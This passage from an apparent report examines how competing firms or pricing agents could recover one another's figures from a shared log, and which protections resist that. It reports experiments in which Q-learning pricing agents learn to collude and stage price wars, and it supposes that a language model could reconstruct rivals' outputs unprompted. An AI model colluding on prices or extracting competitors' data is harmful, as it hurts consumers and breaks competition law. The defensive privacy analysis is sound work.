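In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, each firm has a home market where its costs are lowest, and the firms agree to stay out of one another's markets. Demand in each market changes over time. A firm always notices when a rival enters its home market, and it can set the best price there without knowing anything about the other markets. It can also observe its rivals' costs, which lets it punish an intruder as harshly as possible. Individual sales figures therefore don't help it detect intruders or set prices at home.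 But it can use them to learn which foreign markets have strong demand and what prices it would have to beat there. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that under these conditions, and a technical one about signals, more precise information never makes the agreement easier to sustain and can make it harder.

One of their examples compares firms that see only total industry sales with firms that see everyone's prices and sales. Demand in each market is either high or low, and half the markets are always in each state, so the total doesn't show where demand is high. Suppose there are ten firms, the two demand levels are 3 and 4, selling abroad costs 1 per unit, and demand has a 90 percent chance of staying the same. By their formulas, the most tempting invasion of the other nine markets brings in 12.7 with full information and 10.4 with only the total. To resist it, firms need a discount factor of at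 least about 0.82 with full information and 0.79 with only the total. Full information raises the gain from invading by about a fifth, but it breaks up only cartels whose discount factor falls between 0.79 and 0.82.

The same could happen in a log if A to E each had their own territory. A couldn't tell from the total whose territory was booming. But if A recovered D's output and saw a jump, it would know where to undercut.

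But that result doesn't apply to the five agents in the worked example, because they sell the same product in one market. Sugaya and Wolitzky report that in related work they found full transparency best for colluding firms in two standard models with linear demand, one where firms choose how much of an identical product to make and one where they set prices for somewhat different products. They also work out an example in which firms can't be sure of noticing an intruder. Collusion is easiest there with moderately precise information, because precise information makes cheating too profitable and vague information makes it too hard to detect.

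The historical evidence fits the theory but doesn't establish it. Three of the four cartels that relied heavily on totals also divided up markets, compared with ten of the twenty others in the same survey. Sugaya and Wolitzky call this evidence weak and say the correlation is not statistically significant. They also mention a simpler explanation for the secrecy: members may report more willingly when their rivals won't see the figures. That explanation would not apply to a cartel that could audit its members' books.

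A bidding ring shows the same mechanism more clearly. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2026) studies a detected cartel that chose the winner of each auction in advance. When the ring feared defection, it kept the winner's planned bid secret from the members who were supposed to lose. A loser who knows that bid can be sure of beating it by undercutting it slightly, while one who doesn't may break the agreement and still lose. Using a model fitted to the cartel's bids, the paper estimates that choosing the winning bid partly at random and keeping it secret could raise the ring's profits by about 56 percent.

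Recovering individual figures could therefore weaken a cartel that depends on its members not knowing one another's figures. Publishing only totals also does not guarantee that collusion will be prevented, since some cartels preferred totals.

### Experiments with learning algorithms

Economists have tested whether pricing software can collude with limited information, mostly using Q-learning. A Q-learner keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from each action in each situation, and updates it by trial and error. Its designers don't program it to collude, and it can't communicate with its rivals.

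In *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021) put two Q-learners in a market based on Green and Porter's model. Each agent chose among 15 output levels from 70 to 105 units. The price was either 290 or 310, with equal probability, minus the agents' combined output. In the main version, each agent saw only the previous period's price. In the comparison version, it saw both agents' previous outputs. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions of each version and measured profit on a scale from 0 percent (no collusion) to 100 percent (perfect collusion).

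| What agents see | Profit gain, constant demand | Profit gain, random demand |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents' outputs | 84.2% | 79.7% |
| Price only | 89.6% | 76.3% |

Random demand reduced the agents' gain by 4.4 points when they could see outputs and by 13.4 points when they could see only the price. The difference, about 9 points, is the researchers' estimate of how much imperfect monitoring harms collusion. This estimate roughly doubled when they made demand much more variable, but the agents still achieved a gain of 72 percent.

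The agents also learned something like Green and Porter's price wars. After a low price, they raised output, then gradually lowered it over several periods. They did this whether a rival's extra output or weak demand had caused the low price.

With constant demand, agents that saw only the price earned more than those that saw both outputs. This is probably because the price-only table had 555 entries instead of 3,375, so the agents could explore it more thoroughly, and because simpler strategies may be easier to coordinate. The result probably doesn't support Sugaya and Wolitzky.

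We can learn little from these results about the value of knowing who departed, because with two agents each has only one other to suspect. Totals also fail to hide individual figures in such a market. *Information exchange in cartels* reports that Japan's competition authority refused for this reason to let the only two firms in the titanium sponge industry exchange even aggregate data.

Calzolari and colleagues tested larger groups in which agents saw only the price. The profit gain was 72.7 percent with three agents and 66.6 percent with four. These agents colluded even though they couldn't tell from the price which of their rivals had raised output. The researchers report no matching runs in which three or four agents saw one another's outputs, so we don't know how much more the agents would have earned with that information.

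The agents also learned slowly, needing hundreds of thousands of periods to settle on a strategy. At one period a week, even 100,000 periods would take about 1,900 years. Training in a simulation beforehand only partly solves this. When the researchers matched trained agents with new partners, the gain fell from 75 percent to about 40 percent, then rose above 60 percent within a few thousand periods.

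In one test, *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) let only one of two agents see whether demand was high or low. The uninformed agent treated its rival's price changes as departures and retaliated with low prices, which pushed the informed agent towards charging the same price whatever the demand. Profits were 4.2 percent lower than with two informed agents when the discount factor was 0.96, and 43.2 percent lower when it was 0.76.

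The uninformed agent knew exactly which rival had changed its price, but still punished that rival for only responding to demand. Similarly, an agent that recovers C's output as 25 units may start a pointless fight if C just had a large one-off order.

In *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing*, Wang and Ye (2026) had a third party decide what two Q-learners were told about demand. They compared telling the agents nothing, telling them everything, and a policy called upper censorship, which always reports high demand truthfully but sometimes reports low demand as high. They tested discount factors from 0.50 to 0.99, with 1,000 sessions for each setting.

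Upper censorship produced higher profits than full disclosure, as the theory predicts. Contrary to the theory, patient agents earned more when told nothing about demand than when told everything, while impatient agents earned more with full disclosure. Wang and Ye conclude that restricting information may strengthen collusion when algorithms are patient enough. But their result concerns information about demand. The agents could see each other's previous prices under all three policies, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a log hides rivals' actions.

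None of these experiments lets agents reconstruct a rival's output from overlapping totals, and none uses language models. A Q-learner responds only to the inputs its designer chose, so it wouldn't subtract one total from another unless someone built that in. A language model with access to the log and a spreadsheet could do so without being told to. To measure the effect of recovery, an experiment would need to compare the profits of at least three agents when they see one total, several overlapping totals, or each other's actual outputs.

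## Protections that hold, and their cost with few contributors

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one agent from that agent's data, whatever else they know. The operator therefore doesn't have to guess whether a reader will pool figures with a rival, look up a plant's capacity in a permit or give a language model a year of totals to compare. But this guarantee requires adding random noise, and with five contributors the noise overwhelms the statistic.

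### The definition

Dwork, Naor and colleagues (2010), in *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation*, compare two datasets, X and X′, that are identical except that one includes a contributor missing from the other. Let K be the randomized procedure that turns a dataset into published figures. K gives ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[K(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[K(X′) ∈ S]

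Under differential privacy, one agent's presence or absence can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller value of the privacy parameter ε (epsilon) gives a stronger guarantee. The factor is about 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 1.1 when ε is 0.1. If a reader starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that an agent took part, the result can make them at most 73 percent sure either way when ε is 1, and 52 percent sure when it is 0.1. Dwork and colleagues call the choice of ε a social question and have in mind values from 0.01 to about 1.1.

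For a total, the usual procedure has two steps. The operator first limits each contribution, here by counting any output above 25 units as 25. It then adds a random number *z* from the Laplace distribution, which has the density

(1/2*b*) · e^(−|*z*|/*b*), with *b* = Δ/ε

The sensitivity, Δ, is the most that one agent can change the total. With a limit of 25 units and ε = 1, *b* is 25. The standard deviation is √2 · *b*, or about 35 units.

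Suppose the operator publishes 95 for agents A to E. The true total is 100 if D contributed its 18 units and 82 if it didn't, so the noise was either −5 or 13. A value of −5 is about 1.4 times as likely as 13, so the reader learns very little about whether D took part. No agent can move the total by more than 25 units, and the noise densities at two points 25 apart differ by at most a factor of e, so this ratio is at most e for any agent.

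### Insiders, overlaps and outside data

The inequality holds with everyone else's data fixed, so it also holds against a reader who knows all of that data. If A, B, C and E pool their figures, which sum to 82, they can subtract that sum from an exact total to get D's 18 units, but from a noisy total they get 18 plus noise with a standard deviation of 35. The same is true if an attacker planted those four contributors.

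*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) explains that the guarantee also holds regardless of what other information an adversary has, because it is a property of how the curator answers questions. A reader can still learn that D's plant makes at most 19 units, but the published total adds no more to that knowledge than ε allows.

Overlapping and repeated releases weaken differential privacy, but the operator can calculate by how much in advance, which the two caps don't allow. Suppose the operator adds separate noise to the totals of 120 and 100, with ε = 1 for each. Subtracting one noisy total from the other estimates F's 20 units with an error of 50. Agents A to E contributed to both totals, so their combined ε is 2 in the worst case. An operator who wants an overall ε of 1 can set ε to 0.5 for each total, which doubles the noise.

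The guarantee covers only what goes through the noisy procedure. If the operator also applied the share cap to the true outputs and withheld totals that failed, readers could still learn about those outputs from a missing total. The operator must also set the limit of 25 units without looking at the week's data.

### Conclusions that don't depend on the agent

Differential privacy still lets readers learn about an agent from other people's data. Dwork and Roth give the example of a medical study showing that smoking causes cancer. An insurer that knows someone smokes may then raise that person's premium. They don't count this as a privacy breach, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without that smoker.

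A log of 500 similar agents could report an accurate average of 20 units, and a reader who guessed 20 for D would be off by 2. This guess is allowed because the average would be almost the same without D. Tyson's alleged use of the industry average as a target for its own price increases is also allowed. If C's agent is a copy of B's, B's owner can predict C's choices by running its own agent, and noise in the log can't prevent that.

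The definition also protects one contributor at a time, so the operator has to decide what counts as a contributor. A company that runs A, C and E can move the total by up to 75 units. To protect the company as well as each of its agents, the operator must set Δ at 75, which raises the standard deviation to 106.

### Five agents and 500

For the five agents, whose total is 100 units, noise with a standard deviation of 35 units is 35 percent of the total. The published figure would be within 10 units of the truth only a third of the time. For 500 agents with the same average output, the total is 10,000 units and the same noise is about 0.35 percent of it. The noise doesn't grow with the group because one agent can still change the total by at most 25 units.

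The problem is clearer in the average. With five agents, its error is about 7 units, even though all their true outputs are within 4 units of 20. With 500 agents, the error is 0.07 units.

Noise from a different distribution wouldn't help much. Suppose each of five agents either is absent or produces 25 units, so the possible totals are 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 and 125. If a method is within 12.5 units of the truth with probability *p* in every case, consider what it does when the total is 50. It must land near 50 with probability *p*. Changing one agent takes the total to 25 or 75, so by the definition it must also land near each of those with probability at least *p*/e. The same reasoning gives at least *p*/e² for 0 and for 100, and *p*/e³ for 125. These outcomes exclude one another, so their probabilities add up to at most 1:

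*p* · (1 + 2/e + 2/e² + 1/e³) ≤ 1

This means *p* is at most 49 percent, compared with 39 percent for Laplace noise. Any method with ε = 1 must therefore miss by 12.5 units or more at least half the time for some set of outputs.

An operator can reduce the noise by hiding less. In a small market, everyone may already know who takes part, so the operator may need to hide only how much each agent produced. If it treats every output as between 15 and 25 units, one agent can change the total by 10, and the standard deviation falls to 14. The error in the average is then 2.8 units. But a reader who knows that range could guess an average of 20 without seeing the log.

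The operator could also publish a single yes-or-no answer, such as whether the total was above 90 units, and deliberately give the wrong answer 27 percent of the time. This satisfies the definition with ε = 1. An answer that is right 73 percent of the time may be slightly useful to an agent that wants to know whether everyone had a bad week.

The operator's remaining option is to raise ε. Reducing the error to 5 units requires an ε of about 7, which allows one agent's presence to make a result nearly 1,200 times as likely. The formal guarantee is then very weak, although noise of 5 units would still hide a change of 2 fairly well.

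### A year of weekly releases

If the operator publishes a total every week for a year and wants ε = 1 for each agent's whole record, each release can use only ε = 1/52, because under basic composition the ε values of successive releases add up. The noise is then 52 times larger than for a single release at ε = 1, with a standard deviation of about 1,840 units. That is 18 times the five-agent total and 18 percent of the 500-agent total.

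*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) notes that some procedures really do lose this much. To do better, the operator has to accept a small extra probability, δ (delta), on the right side of the inequality:

Pr[K(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[K(X′) ∈ S] + δ

Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan proved the advanced composition theorem in 2010, according to *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022). If each of *k* releases has parameter ε and no δ of its own, the whole series satisfies the relaxed definition with δ′ and

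ε′ = √(2*k* · ln(1/δ′)) · ε + *k* · ε · (e^ε − 1)

*Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) gives the formula in this form. The first term grows with the square root of the number of releases, because losses in different weeks partly cancel. With 52 releases, ε′ = 1 and δ′ of one in a million, each week can use an ε of about 0.0255. The noise is then 39 times larger than for a single release, instead of 52 times larger under simple addition. With fewer than about 30 releases, the formula gives a worse result than simple addition, so it doesn't help an operator who publishes monthly for a year. Over ten years of weekly totals, it reduces the factor from 520 to about 124.

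The formula also somewhat overstates the total loss. *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015) found that the advanced bound was 30 to 40 percent too high in its test case. The operator can gain more by switching to Gaussian noise, which suits the relaxed definition.

| Agents | One release | 52 releases, basic composition | 52 releases, advanced composition | 52 releases, Gaussian noise |
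|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35% | 1,840% | 1,390% | 760% |
| 50 | 3.5% | 184% | 139% | 76% |
| 500 | 0.35% | 18% | 14% | 7.6% |
| 5,000 | 0.035% | 1.8% | 1.4% | 0.76% |

The percentages are the standard deviation of the noise relative to one week's total, with an average output of 20 units and an overall ε of 1. An error of 5 percent requires about 36 agents for a single release and about 760 for a year of weekly releases with Gaussian noise.

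Accepting a δ can matter even more when the operator answers many different questions. In *Lower bounds in differential privacy*, De (2011) constructed a family of questions for which any method without a δ needs noise proportional to the number of questions, up to a limit set by the data. The family is contrived, so his result doesn't show that a series of weekly totals needs that much noise.

Publishing less often is a simpler way to reduce the relative error. An agent limited to 25 units a week can change an annual total by at most 1,300. One annual total needs noise of about 1,840 units, the same as for a weekly total above, but the five agents produce 5,200 units in a year. The error is 35 percent of the total, the same as when only a single week is protected, and for 500 agents it is 0.35 percent. If readers are willing to wait for one annual figure, the operator can protect the whole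 year without losing relative accuracy.

### One action or a whole history

These calculations hide an agent's entire record. Dwork and colleagues call this user-level privacy and distinguish it from event-level privacy, which hides one action at a time. Their example of event-level privacy is a website where people check whether they might have H1N1 flu. Most people visit about once, so hiding one visit hides nearly everything. But people use a search engine repeatedly, so hiding any one search would leave the pattern of their searches exposed.

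Agents that report every week are more like the search engine's users, but event-level privacy needs much less noise. One week's output affects only that week's total, so the operator can use ε = 1 every week and keep the noise at 35 units. A log of 500 agents would have an error of 0.35 percent each week.

Event-level privacy protects less when a reader can average more releases. Suppose C raises its output from 20 units to 25 and keeps it there, and its four rivals pool their figures. To detect the change, they need an error of about 2.5 units, half the increase. With noise of 35 units a week, that takes about 200 weeks, or nearly four years. If the agents reported the same quantities every minute, it would take less than three and a half hours. Event-level privacy may be good enough for a slow log, but software agents can produce 200 entries in a few hours.

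The amount of noise needed also depends on what the operator publishes. One week's output affects every later year-to-date total, so adding fresh noise to each of 52 such totals again raises the noise's standard deviation to 1,840. *Continual Mean Estimation Under User-Level Privacy* (2022) notes that the error of this naive approach grows in proportion to the number of releases, while the error of the binary tree method grows only logarithmically.

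The binary tree method groups weeks into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and adds noise once to each block's total. The operator adds up a few of these noisy totals to get a running total. For example, the running total for the first 13 weeks combines a block of eight, a block of four and a single week. Each week belongs to only one block of each size, so its output affects few of the noisy totals.

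For a year of weekly data, the tree's running total has a standard deviation of up to about 470 units. Adding up the noisy weekly totals gives a smaller one, about 255 units by the end of the year. The tree is more accurate only when there are many more releases. In a log updated every minute for a year, the running total would have an error of about 3,100 units with the tree and 25,600 without it.

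*Tight Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Harrison and Leeman, 2026) proves that no method can beat the best version of the tree by more than a constant factor as the number of releases grows, even if the operator has all the data in advance. The result concerns event-level privacy and doesn't establish which method is best for 52 releases.

Protecting whole histories is harder. Dwork and colleagues proved that no method can do so while accurately reporting a figure that repeatedly rises by a large amount, such as a running total of output. Dong, Luo and Yi, in *Continual Observation under User-level Differential Privacy*, also found that the 2010 methods for whole histories gave weak accuracy guarantees, unlike the methods for single events.

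### LinkedIn's budgets

LinkedIn turned these rules into a product for advertisers, which as of November 2020 it offered only to trusted partners. Advertisers could ask which articles were popular with a chosen group of members, and the system added noise to the ranking and the counts. It counted each answer against a monthly budget, and an analyst who used up the budget could only repeat old questions or wait for the next month.

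Rogers and colleagues set the parameters by working through specific attacks:

- An analyst might ask the same question every day for 30 days and average the answers. With ε = 0.15 per result, the average would round to the true count about 11 percent of the time if the data didn't change.
- An analyst might ask two questions whose groups differ by one person and subtract. They chose a budget of about 3,000 results so that few of the counts in both answers would happen to have almost no noise.
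- A separate budget of 30 calls limited the chance that an article read by only one member would appear in a list.

Most analysts would not have noticed either limit. More than 93 percent used fewer than 3,000 results in a month, and more than 95 percent made fewer than 30 calls that counted toward a limit.

Adding up the parameters for 3,000 results at 0.15 each would give a monthly ε of 450. A tighter composition formula reduced this to 34.9, but that still allows probabilities to differ by a factor of more than a quadrillion, so the formal guarantee provides almost no protection. Rogers and colleagues partly concede this when they say that the protection stops being very meaningful above an ε of about 1. They argue that a strict limit would have let an analyst see perhaps one list of ten articles. In practice, the protection comes from the noise and the budgets, which they tested against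 attacks they had thought of.

LinkedIn also assumed that analysts don't share results. It gave each analyst a separate privacy budget, so two who colluded would have twice as much. To stop analysts from averaging out the noise, the system gave everyone the same noise for the same question on the same day. The operator of a log shared by competitors can't assume that they keep results to themselves, so it would need one budget for all readers.

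LinkedIn could tolerate noise of about 19 people per count because many of its groups had thousands of members. The other deployments that Rogers and colleagues list, at Google, Apple and Microsoft, also draw on large populations. No deployment for a handful of competing firms seems to have appeared by late 2026, and recent theory gives no reason to expect one. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026), for example, is part of a line of work on tighter bounds for the privacy loss from repeated queries, but even a single release is too noisy for five agents.

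### Cheaper protections against particular attacks

An operator with few contributors will probably have to publish exact figures or nothing, and can then choose protections that each stop some of the attacks.

Fixed groups that don't overlap stop readers from subtracting one total from another for the same date, but an insider can still subtract its own figure from its group's total. If an agent changes groups, a reader can also compare the totals before and after. Separate groups require more contributors. With a minimum of five agents per group, two totals need ten agents, and six agents allow only one.

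Releasing a total only once prevents comparisons over time, including the regression on attendance, but it doesn't help if the release contains overlapping totals. It also removes most of the reason for keeping a log, though it suits a one-off study of pay or prices.

A longer delay doesn't prevent recovery, but it gives an agent that breaks an understanding more time before the others notice. With a 13-week delay, C could sell 65 extra units before its rivals saw any sign of them.

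Withholding participant lists and ranks removes information readers need to interpret a difference or narrow a range. This helps less in a market with six sellers, where everyone may already know who is in the log and who is largest. Honest readers also have a harder time judging what the average represents without the lists and ranks.

### Auditing each question

An operator who answers requests can check each new request against everything already released, and refuse it if the combination would expose an agent. If the totals are exact, the operator can use the test for exact recovery, so it would refuse to release the total of 100 after publishing the total of 120.

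The refusal can itself reveal information. Suppose the operator has published the total of 100 and a reader asks for the largest output of any of the five agents. If the answer were 24, the reader couldn't work out any agent's exact output. If it were 20, all five must have produced 20, because five outputs of at most 20 can add up to 100 only if they are all equal. An auditor who looked at the true answer before deciding would refuse only if it were 20, so the refusal would reveal every agent's output.

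*Query Auditing*, a University of Texas lecture, presents simulatable auditing as the solution. The auditor decides whether to answer using only the questions asked and the answers already given, not the hidden data. It refuses if any set of outputs that fits the earlier answers would make the new answer revealing. For example, five outputs of 20 fit a total of 100, and a maximum of 20 would then reveal all five, so the auditor refuses to give the maximum whatever the true outputs are. The reader could have predicted the refusal, so it reveals nothing new.

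This protection also makes the auditor refuse harmless answers, including the 24 in the worked example. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes another method for a mix of totals, maximums, minimums and other statistics, and claims that it avoids leaks from refusals.

The test for exact totals is already simulatable, because it depends only on which agents each total covers, not on what they produced. But it prevents only exact recovery. It would release five of the six totals that each leave out one agent, and readers who know the share cap could use those five to narrow most agents' outputs to small ranges. If an auditor used the true outputs to check how narrow these ranges are, its refusals could again reveal something about those outputs.

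Auditing also depends on what the operator knows about its readers. The operator must count each reader's own output as an answer already given, and if readers may pool their figures, it must treat them as one reader. If any four agents might pool theirs, it can't release even the total of 100. It also can't account for outside data it has never seen. In a weekly log, it can't treat an agent's output last week as its output this week, so it may approve a series of totals from which readers can closely estimate the agent's average.

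Dwork and Roth point out that in large systems, checking queries can also take too much computation, and that with a rich enough query language, there may be no procedure for deciding whether two queries together expose someone. Neither problem arises with six agents and plain totals.

### Secure aggregation

With the protections described so far, the operator sees every entry. Contributors may not want that, especially if the operator is a vendor that also works for their rivals. Secure aggregation lets contributors compute a total without showing anyone their individual figures.

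One version uses two servers run by different organizations. Each agent splits its output into two random-looking numbers that add up to the output, ignoring multiples of 1,000. D might send 77 to one server and 941 to the other, which add up to 1,018, or 18 without the 1,000. Neither number alone reveals anything about D's output. Each server adds up the numbers it receives, and the two sums together give the total output, 100. The method fails if the servers share the individual numbers they received.

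Boyd and colleagues use the same idea in their service for people worried about oversharing. Their system can answer new questions after contributors have gone offline. They decided against differential privacy because the noise could obscure whether a small count was above or below the threshold. It is a research system, but it takes less than a second per query on up to a million records, which suggests that computation wouldn't be the obstacle for a log of six agents.

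But secure aggregation protects only the inputs. Readers still receive exact totals, so they can subtract their own figures or compare overlapping totals as before. The paper *Differential Privacy* notes in a footnote on such methods that "if the function is inherently disclosive then privacy is abandoned."

Hiding individual outputs from the operator can also make other safeguards harder to apply. The operator can't check the outputs against invoices, and needs extra cryptography to enforce a share cap or limit each contribution to 25 units. Planted contributors also become harder to spot.

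Contributors can combine it with differential privacy so that the servers add noise before anyone sees a total. Dwork and Roth note that a protocol run by the participants can replace the trusted curator. Contributors then don't have to trust one operator with the data, but with five agents the total would still have an error of 35 units.

### Protections compared

| Protection | Subtracting own or pooled figures | Overlapping totals | Comparing releases over time | Outside data | Main cost with few contributors |
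|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five contributors and a 25% share cap | Limits one insider's ceiling, not its guess from the average | No | No | No | Some totals go unpublished |
| Fixed groups that don't overlap | No | Yes | No | No | Often only one group is possible |
| A single release | No | No | Yes | No | No monitoring |
| Longer delay | No, but the figure is older | No, but the figure is older | No, but the figure is older | No, but the figure is older | Stale benchmarks |
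| No participant lists or ranks | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Readers can't judge coverage |
| Simulatable auditing for exact recovery | Only if the auditor counts what readers know | Exact recovery only | Exact recovery only | No | Many refusals |
| Secure aggregation | No | No | No | No | Hides inputs only from the operator |
| Differential privacy for one action | Yes, for that action | Yes, within the budget | Hides one week, not a long-run average | Yes, for that action | Error of 35% for five agents |
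| Differential privacy for a whole history | Yes | Yes, within the budget | Yes, within the budget | Yes | Error of several times the total for five agents over a year |
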